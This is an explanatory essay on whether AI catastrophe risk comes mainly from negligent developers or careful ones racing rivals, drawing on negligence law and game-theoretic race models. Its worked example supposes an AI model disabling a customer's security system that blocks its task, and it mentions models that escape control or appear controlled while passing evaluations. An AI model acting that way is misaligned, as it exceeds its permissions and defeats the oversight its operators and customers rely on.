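# Does the danger from AI come mainly from careless developers or from careful developers under competition?

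## The competing explanations and how to tell them apart

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many researchers think that such systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping the control of the people who run them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population. No AI system has caused harm on that scale, so claims about what would cause such a catastrophe are forecasts.

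Some people attribute the danger to negligent companies that skip precautions a sensible firm would take. Others think careful companies would fail too, because rivals hurry them or because some faults stay hidden until they do damage. Inspectors and lawsuits can do a good deal about negligence, but less about a race between companies in different countries, and very little about a fault that nobody knows how to look for.

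### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. In the process Ramakrishnan (2026) describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the developer first trains a baseline model on a very large body of data, including much of the text on the internet. The baseline model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and it consists of a long list of numbers called weights. The developer then makes the model more capable through extra training on specialised data (fine-tuning) and through reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some outputs and penalises others. Finally, the developer uses the model inside the company and releases it to the public.

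Developers can take precautions at every stage. During baseline training, they can leave dangerous material out of the data. They can guard the weights against theft, since anyone who copies them has the model. During later training, they can watch for faults in the reward. For example, when OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Grey and Segerie recount that the run continued while the researchers slept, and that when they woke, the model was writing fluent and maximally offensive text.

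Before releasing a model, the developer runs evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Staff may use a model well before the public does, so some safeguards, such as limits on its internet access, have to be in place before the release tests are complete. A company that sells access through its own servers can admit users in stages or withdraw a faulty model, but a company that publishes the weights can do neither.

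Nearly all of these precautions take time as well as money. Someone at the company decides how many weeks to spend on evaluations and whether a doubtful result delays the launch. Negligence and competition both affect that decision, and an outsider who sees only that a test was shortened cannot tell which was the cause.

### What counts as carelessness

Calling a developer careless requires a standard of care. American negligence law supplies one, and its best-known statement comes from a case about a barge. The law already covers AI. Frontier developers owe reasonable care to everyone their work foreseeably endangers, according to an analysis in Lawfare, an outlet for writing on law and national security.

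In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke from her moorings in New York harbour, after men from a tug had readjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether his absence was a fault of the barge's owner. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling of the federal appeals court in New York, he made the owner's duty depend on the probability P that a barge breaks away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

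B < P × L.

According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts would weigh much the same things in a suit against an AI developer: the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the harm and the burden of the safeguards. Economists usually apply the Hand rule to one precaution at a time, comparing its cost with how much it lowers the expected loss. Feldman and Kim's *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* argues that Hand's own test was somewhat different, but the economists' version is easier to calculate with.

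Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, is about to release a model that works unattended on its customers' computer networks. A known four-week evaluation would cost $5 million, counting staff, computing power and what customers lose by waiting. It would cut the chance of a failure that does $2 billion of damage from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. That lowers the expected loss by $10 million, twice what the evaluation costs, so Alder would be careless to skip it. Four more weeks would cost another $5 million but cut the chance only to 1 in 250. That lowers the expected loss by just $2 million, so Alder could skip the extra weeks without being careless.

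A developer is careless if it omits precautions that were known, available and worth taking at the time, and careful if it takes them, even if it still fails.

The rule is hard to apply to AI because people can disagree about what counts as the burden. Suppose that the four-week delay would also lose Alder $40 million of sales to its rival, Birch. The evaluation would then cost Alder $45 million and save at most $10 million. Most of the extra $40 million is not a cost to society, because Birch gains the sales that Alder loses and the customers get a similar product. Alder is therefore prudent to skip the evaluation if B includes the lost sales, and negligent if it doesn't. Much of the disagreement between those who blame carelessness and those who blame competition is about whether to include lost sales, and it arises before they consider any evidence.

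It is more useful to leave the lost sales out of B and record them separately as competitive pressure, meaning the loss a developer expects if it slows down for safety while its rivals do not. A developer that drops the evaluation for fear of losing sales to Birch then counts as both careless and under pressure. This convention works less well if Birch is much more careless, because some risk then moves to Birch along with the customers. Some people argue for keeping a careful developer in the lead for this reason.

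P is harder to estimate than B. If the loss would be $10 trillion, a precaution that lowers the probability by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100 million, but nobody can measure a change that small. A developer can also keep P unknown by not investigating. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage companies from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which is one of his reasons for wanting regulation before release as well as liability afterwards. "Known" therefore has to mean known in the field or discoverable by an ordinary search, so that a company can't count as careful by staying ignorant.

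A whole industry may also be lax. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. The tugs' owner lost in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), although only one line of coastal carriers supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the few who had thought radios necessary were right.

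Custom still affects what counts as careful, however. In the *Anna C* case, Hand left open whether the custom of the harbour should decide if an attendant had to stay aboard at night. When every company in an industry skips a test, the omission looks normal to judges, engineers and customers, and the standard applied in practice can fall. The standard can also fall without any court noticing. If no company pays for research into better tests, there are no better tests to omit, and every developer in the industry could meet the definition of careful.

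### The explanations and who holds them

Those who see careless developers as the main danger argue that much of the harm would fall on other people. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as that of human extinction), expects reckless and negligent deployment unless regulation prevents it, as with any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders. Grey and Segerie list corporate indifference, which they define as going ahead with a product despite knowing that it does harm, among the factors that make every AI risk worse. One of their examples is Ford, which by their account knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions and calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, whereas the Hand formula for negligence would have compared the cost of the recall with the victims' expected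 losses.

Developers can be careless in this sense without feeling careless. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger warned that a researcher who hears of "recklessness risk" may assume the warning is for somebody else because he does not feel reckless at work. The Hand rule avoids this problem because it concerns the precautions a developer omitted, not how its staff felt.

People who blame competition argue that the usual categories of AI risk omit it. Those categories were misuse, where someone uses a system for a bad purpose, and accidents, where a system does something unintended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which considers the incentives and surroundings in which people act. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can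 be more useful to know what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) likewise treat the "AI race" as a separate category, in which competitive pressure drives companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest.

The mechanism is a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its precautions because others have done so or may do so. If Birch cuts its testing, it launches sooner and takes customers from Alder. Alder then cuts its own testing to keep up. In Grey and Segerie's account of this kind of contest, the companies end up with less safety work than any of them would prefer and in much the same relative positions as before. A company that hurries because of its rivals is also part of the reason they hurry. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, which discusses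 the race for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), grants that most of the risks are already present once an adversary is racing, but adds that one's own conduct affects how likely the adversary is to race.

Besides making developers careless, competition can cause a developer that takes every known precaution to fail, because it leaves less time to discover new ones. Suppose a better evaluation is six months from completion. A developer without rivals could wait for it, but a developer in a race releases now, after running every test that exists. This is the clearest case of a careful developer failing under competition. It is easy to overlook because an investigator who compares the developer's conduct with the best practice of the day finds nothing wrong.

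The remaining explanation is ignorance, where harm comes from a failure mode that nobody had identified before it occurred. Grey and Segerie use "accident" for harm that occurs despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices, and they treat the unpredictability of AI as a further problem. In 2021, for instance, forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022; it scored 50.3 per cent. This is evidence that people misjudge what models can do, but only indirect evidence that they misjudge how models fail. Still, a developer that misjudges a model's abilities by so much may well test it for the wrong dangers.

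A danger can also be known in general terms and still go undetected by every test. The usual example is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Hendrycks and his co-authors classify this under "rogue AIs" and include the possibility that a model appears to be under control when it is not. Such a model could pass its evaluations. Some researchers go further and believe that no amount of care would be enough with present methods.

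These positions overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate category for organisational risks, which includes companies carelessly suppressing their own staff's warnings as well as accidents that arise from complexity and may not involve carelessness. Krueger, who expects negligence by default, also thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that "structural" can suggest that nobody in particular did wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger saw the rhetorical point but worried that people would think making developers more careful was the whole solution, and would overlook the incentives that push developers towards less caution.

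Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, distinguishes two kinds of developer in a way that separates pressure from character. A "rushed reasonable developer" would like to be cautious but is too hurried to implement its safety measures carefully. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Both are rushed, so time pressure cannot explain the difference between them. A rushed reasonable developer can still be at fault. If the benefits of a few more weeks of testing would have outweighed the burden of delay, it was careless under the Hand rule, even if its staff sincerely regretted the deadline.

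### The care, rivalry and knowledge tests

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that each way of looking at AI risk carries a hidden counterfactual, a claim about what would have to change for the harm not to happen. The accident perspective points to a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. From the structural perspective, a change in one person's behaviour would often leave the level of risk about where it was. One can turn these counterfactuals into tests and apply them to a particular harm:

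- **Care test:** would the developer have avoided the harm by taking the precautions known at the time?
- **Rivalry test:** would the developer have avoided the harm if it had had no rivals?
- **Knowledge test:** would the harm have occurred even with known precautions and no rivals, because nobody could have foreseen or detected it?

In the Alder example, Alder's model is working on a customer's network when it disables a security system that blocks its task, and intruders then do $2 billion of damage. The table gives four histories that could have led to this event. In the two where Alder skipped the evaluation, we assume that running it would have exposed the fault and that Alder would have repaired it.

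| What happened at Alder | Care test | Rivalry test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers skipped the evaluation to save money; no rival was close | Yes | No | No |
| Managers skipped the evaluation because Birch was about to launch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alder ran the evaluation and the model passed; a better one was six months away, and without Birch Alder would have waited for it | No | Yes | No |
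| Alder ran the evaluation and the model passed; nobody had, or was developing, a test that would have caught the fault | No | No | Yes |

Both camps can claim the second history. A critic of Alder will say that the company skipped a test it should have run, a critic of the race will say that Alder would have run the test if Birch had not existed, and both are right. The third history is the pure case of a careful developer under competition. It is also the hardest to establish, because it depends on what Alder would have done without Birch. No investigator can observe that, and a company has every reason to say it would have waited.

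For some events, all three answers are no. Suppose Alder skipped the evaluation to save money and would have done so even without rivals. Suppose also that if Alder had run the evaluation and held its model back for repairs, the same customer would have bought Birch's model, which had the same fault. Neither Alder's care alone nor Birch's absence alone would have saved the customer, but care by both companies would have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe have this situation in mind, and the remedy is to apply the care test to the whole industry as well as to the single firm.

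Real accidents usually have mixed causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The care test gives a clear yes, and the knowledge test a clear no. The result of the rivalry test is doubtful, since engineers in a company without competitors also have a chief executive to impress.

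The judges in the *Anna C* case reasoned in the same way and divided the loss. Even if the attendant had been aboard, nobody would have heeded his protests about the mooring lines, so his absence did not cause the barge to break away, and the barge's owner could recover in full for the collision damage. But he would have found the leak and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. The Second Circuit therefore split the cost of the sinking equally between the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug, because each had failed in a way that contributed to it. The equal shares came from a rule for dividing costs, and nobody had measured how much each failure contributed.

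The same difficulty affects the word "mainly". Suppose that, of a hundred possible catastrophes, careful developers would prevent 50 and an end to rivalry would prevent 70. Both figures include 40 catastrophes that either change would be enough to prevent, as in the second history in the table. The remaining 20, the share for ignorance, would happen even with both changes. The shares for care, rivalry and ignorance therefore add up to 140 rather than 100. Because the shares can overlap, a large share for competition is not evidence of a small share for carelessness.

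If "mainly" means the largest share of the risk, competition is the main cause in this example. But if making every developer careful costs a tenth as much as ending the rivalry, someone with a limited budget would do better to treat carelessness as the main cause, because preventing each catastrophe costs far less. Once every developer is careful, ending the rivalry prevents only 30 more catastrophes instead of 70.

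## Mathematical models of developers in a race

The rivalry test depends on what a developer would have done without rivals, which no investigator can observe. Researchers can model it instead, using game theory. A researcher writes down what each developer wants and can do, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own. The researcher can then remove the rivals from the model and compare what the developer does in each case. A small change in the assumptions can reverse the result.

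### Skimping on safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that several later papers extend or dispute. In it, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a team's precautions lower its score. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

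Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case to derive is the one in which everyone's capability is public. Suppose Alder leads Birch in capability by an amount Δ and chooses safety level s. Birch has two options:

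- It can let Alder win. Birch then expects s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake Alder by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Birch then wins and expects about s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. If Alder is any safer than Δ/e, it loses the race. It therefore chooses

s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

Suppose Alder's capability is 1.5 and Birch's is 1.1, with enmity at its maximum of 1. Alder's lead is 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. If Birch's capability were only 0.5, Alder would be completely safe even at full enmity. Alder is less safe when Birch is close behind, even though Birch never builds anything in these examples.

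If Alder instead insists on complete safety, a lead of 0.4 with full enmity lets Birch overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster is then 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if Alder races. With a lead of 0.6, Alder's restraint still lets Birch win, but it raises the risk from 40 per cent to 60. So in this model, the argument for keeping a careful developer in front, even if it must take less care to stay there, works only when that developer is well ahead.

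The overall chance of disaster is the average chance over all the capabilities the teams might have. Armstrong and colleagues derive formulas for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. The table shows the results of those formulas for four settings.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
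| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity raises the danger because a team that fears its rival's success will accept more risk to prevent it. In the public case, more teams also raise the danger because the best two teams are closer together on average. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so going from two teams to five halves it.

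Knowledge of capabilities is harmful because it shows a team when a small cut in safety would be enough to win. In the first row of the table, if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds a point of risk. The gain is no larger than the loss, so both teams stay completely safe. Once capabilities are public, a team that is slightly behind knows that a slight cut is enough to win, so the leader has to cut first.

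Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, as in the last row, where skimping counts for more than skill and enmity is moderate. More teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. In that case only weak teams skimp, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams. For example, with e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

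### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, together they put more of it into speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous. The extra danger comes only from the division, since the industry has no more money or computing power than before.

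The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but when it is larger, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A made-up example shows how that can be rational. Suppose the first AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise earns its builder 10. The builder's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so every firm would rather that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the catastrophe, with no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −20. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region*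 uses a different kind of model, in which each side fears that the other will move first, to explain why the United States and China speed up investment while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic.

The argument holds only if one firm's exit leaves the danger about the same. A firm that expected its exit to slow everybody down would have a reason to leave. In fact, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm that can credibly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. The commitment must be credible because a rival that expects the firm to change its mind has no reason to respond.

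Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they increase its danger only when the market is larger than the critical size. According to the University of Chicago account, they can make a market with few firms safer, because each firm can put resources into safety as well as speed. Restricting every developer's computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous.

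### What rivals can see

Armstrong's finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the extreme assumption that a team with any lead, however small, is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) allow luck to affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning a rival's capability leads developers to compete less if they are far apart and more if they are close. According to an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, and is often safer when luck matters more.

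A close race is not always the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or that only moderately dislikes its rival, uses the risky technology only if it catches up. But a capable state that is slightly behind a bitter enemy will use it while still behind, so catching up reduces the shared danger. Armstrong's model cannot produce this result because its teams choose only once and cannot wait and learn.

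Information also has a different value when developers act over time, because a developer that can see what its rival is doing can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster may occur at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's does.

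The reasoning is easiest to follow when the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β but the hazard hangs over them. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), in safety. Both firms are at least as well off pacing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

A leader loses more when it slows down alone. If its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up growth at rate (1 − g)α, and it gains from slowing only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

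With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits for λ are 0.5 and 1. If λ is below 0.5, the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. If λ is above 1, racing at all times is not an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down whatever its rival did. Between the limits, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to, so the danger in this range comes from a lack of trust.

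Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which each firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival can respond. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. When the hazard is in the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. This is the opposite of Armstrong's result because Armstrong's teams have only one move. A team that learns a rival is close can use that move to try to beat it, but the teams cannot reward or punish one another.

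*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models when firms will stop for good. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain limit. If firms learn this only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, both race until the disaster, although both are in fact rational and would have stopped together. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

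In both models, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Firms that also cared about the public's losses would be more willing to slow down, so the models may overstate how much conscientious developers would race.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the causes of haste separately. Gan imagines three laboratories in a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

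Gan distinguishes three reasons to hurry:

- **Discounting:** the lab prefers money now to money later. A lab without rivals would feel this too.
- **Shared hazard:** the lab's speed endangers all three labs, but it counts only its own third of the loss.
- **Contest:** arriving earlier improves the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize from the others.

He then asks how much one more month of delay would have to lower the hazard for a lab to accept it. In his main scenario, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75 per cent of a lab's expected payoff, with 0.25 per cent coming from discounting and 2.5 per cent from better odds of winning the prize. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, it will wait only if delay lowers the industry's total hazard by three times as much, about 8.3 percentage points. Labs under a common rule would accept the month's delay for a reduction of 0.25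 points, because they count the whole hazard and a shared delay does not change who wins.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes the causes. The duration in the second row follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| Condition | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
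| Speed no longer affects who wins, but each lab counts a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest lowers the risk by 63 points and making each lab count its full hazard lowers it by 42, but doing both lowers it by only 69. The effects overlap because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any prize. The contest therefore accounts for 91 per cent of the 69-point reduction if Gan removes it first and 39 per cent if he removes it second, an average of 65 per cent. In a second scenario, where the racing labs face a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44 per cent, and the shared hazard accounts for more of the reduction than the contest does.

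These percentages are much less reliable than they look. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk for racing labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan's own model produces the other durations and risks in the table. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability. Discounting and shared hazard could not explain so much haste in his model, so he set the strength of the contest at the level that would. The contest's large role therefore comes mostly from the assumed 50 per cent. For a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits that assumption.

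Other results depend less on that division. If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to capability only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A voluntary change by one careful lab achieves roughly a quarter of the benefit of a rule for every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, however, a little restraint can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

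Labs in a race offset part of the benefit of extra safety work by taking more risks. When Gan raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of every lab's computing power, the racing labs increase their capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Stafford and colleagues describe the same response between states, and find that making a technology somewhat safer can even increase the total risk, because a state may then deploy a version it would otherwise have held back.

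### When competition improves safety

All of these models assume that safety slows a developer down and that a disaster harms everyone. Tsoy (2026) changes both assumptions in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and reaches a different result. In this model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If an agency's chatbot insults a customer or gives bad legal advice, that agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Training data that prevents such accidents reduces these losses, so safety helps the agency compete.

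Under these conditions, competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Sales taken from rivals are a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry. The formulas in Tsoy imply that with five firms selling moderately similar products, a firm's reward for lowering its accident costs is about 2.3 times what it would be if the firms maximised their joint profit.

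Even here, competition does not help in every respect. When there are more firms, each earns lower profits and has less reason to invest. The provider may also invest too little, because its negotiated fees capture only part of the benefit that customers get from a safer AI model. The mathematical model covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks. A travel agency can lose customers over a rude chatbot, but nobody can switch suppliers after a catastrophe. Competition is therefore more likely to improve safety where harm is frequent, visible and costly to the company that caused it.

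### Pressure and selection

Competition can raise the danger in two ways that are easy to confuse, pressure and selection. Pressure leads each developer to take fewer precautions than it would without rivals. With selection, no developer changes its conduct, but the least cautious one determines the outcome.

The scoring rule in *Racing to the Precipice* can select a careless winner even when no team changes its behaviour in response to competition. Suppose five equally capable teams have fixed safety levels, four at 0.95 and one at 0.5. The team at 0.5 has the highest score and wins, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The other four teams' care does not reduce that chance.

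In the equilibria that Armstrong and colleagues calculate, by contrast, the danger comes entirely from competitive pressure. All the teams have the same aims and respond to their circumstances in the same way, and the most capable team always wins, so the model cannot show whether competition favours reckless people. If real developers differ in character, competition would add to the danger by favouring the reckless ones, unless the more careful developers are also the more capable.

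The rivalry test detects pressure but can miss selection. The fifth team would have behaved the same way without rivals, so its answer on the test is no. But an industry with five developers is more likely to include a reckless one than an industry with two. A minimum standard for all five teams would help, while relieving pressure on the four careful ones would not.

Selection can do harm even if every developer is careful and wants only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects them all. Each person honestly estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. If one of them judges it beneficial, it goes ahead, even if all the others judge it harmful and hold back.

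Suppose five developers have each built a model that would be dangerous to release. Each examines its model conscientiously, but has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 per cent. There is therefore a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases. For N developers with an error probability p, the chance is

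1 − (1 − p)^N,

which comes to 65 per cent for ten developers. Nobody in the example is greedy, hurried or careless, and the developers need not even be competitors.

If the dangerous model is released in this way, the answer to all three tests can be no. The developer that released it took the known precautions and would have made the same mistake without rivals. The danger could also have been foreseen, since other developers probably saw it. A practice of consulting them would have helped. If a majority of the five had to approve a release, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 41 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Once such consultation becomes an established precaution, a developer that ignores it fails the care test.

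The calculation depends on the developers' errors being independent. If all five use the same evaluation and it misses a danger, they will tend to make the same mistake. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one releases is 10 per cent, the same as for a single developer, but all five release whenever one does, so a majority vote would not prevent it.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in such a situation share their information, defer to a vote or an institution, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, where the estimates are as uncertain as the value of the action, four people acting separately should each go ahead only if the apparent benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. They also concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority, and that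 whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, might have kept quiet if they had followed this advice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. The objection is weaker where one mistake could be irreversible, because a society can benefit from many bold experiments only if it survives the failures.

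### What the models assume about developers

In the race models, every developer calculates its own advantage correctly. A developer may take fewer precautions than the public good requires, which is careless by the standard of the Hand rule, but it does so because it benefits. No developer skips an easy test through laziness, overconfidence or confusion. The models can show that competition is enough to produce dangerous conduct, but not how much of the danger comes from competition and how much from ordinary negligence, because they leave negligence of that kind out.

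The models also mostly leave out ignorance. Armstrong's teams choose their exact probability of disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms know how the hazard depends on capability. Real developers know neither. According to the equations, a developer that thinks a large danger is small will race, and removing its rivals might not prevent a disaster. A developer that discovered the true hazard might slow down without any agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh's leader does when λ is high. In that case, better evidence about the danger would produce some of the restraint that people usually expect from a treaty or a law.

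The models also assume that each company has a single aim. Real companies have founders, investors, safety staff and boards who disagree, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much any of them fears a rival's success. Nobody has measured Armstrong's e for an AI company, or the strength of Gan's contest, so researchers can choose values that suit their own view of competition, with larger values making it look more important.

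The models' predictions about whether precautions will increase or decrease are easier to test than their numerical predictions. Most of the race models imply that developers take fewer precautions when more depends on winning, and several imply that they also take fewer when they have more rivals. Researchers can test both predictions by having people play a race game and counting the risks they take.

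## Experiments and statistics on competition and risk-taking

Researchers can't add or remove an AI company to see how the others react, so they have run role-playing exercises, watched volunteers race for small sums of money, and measured the quality of work in other fields where some people face more rivals than others.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through a website that pays research participants. They analysed the choices of 338, since most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps.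 They then saw each other's choice.

Unsafe development also earned more points in the short run. A player earned 2.4 points for an unsafe choice and 1 for a safe one if the rival was safe, or 2 and 0.6 if the rival was unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and nobody knew in advance which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

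A winner who had developed unsafely risked a setback at the end, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

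The table shows the average number of points a player gets by making the same choice in every round, calculated with the payoff formulas in Fernández Domingos and Han.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

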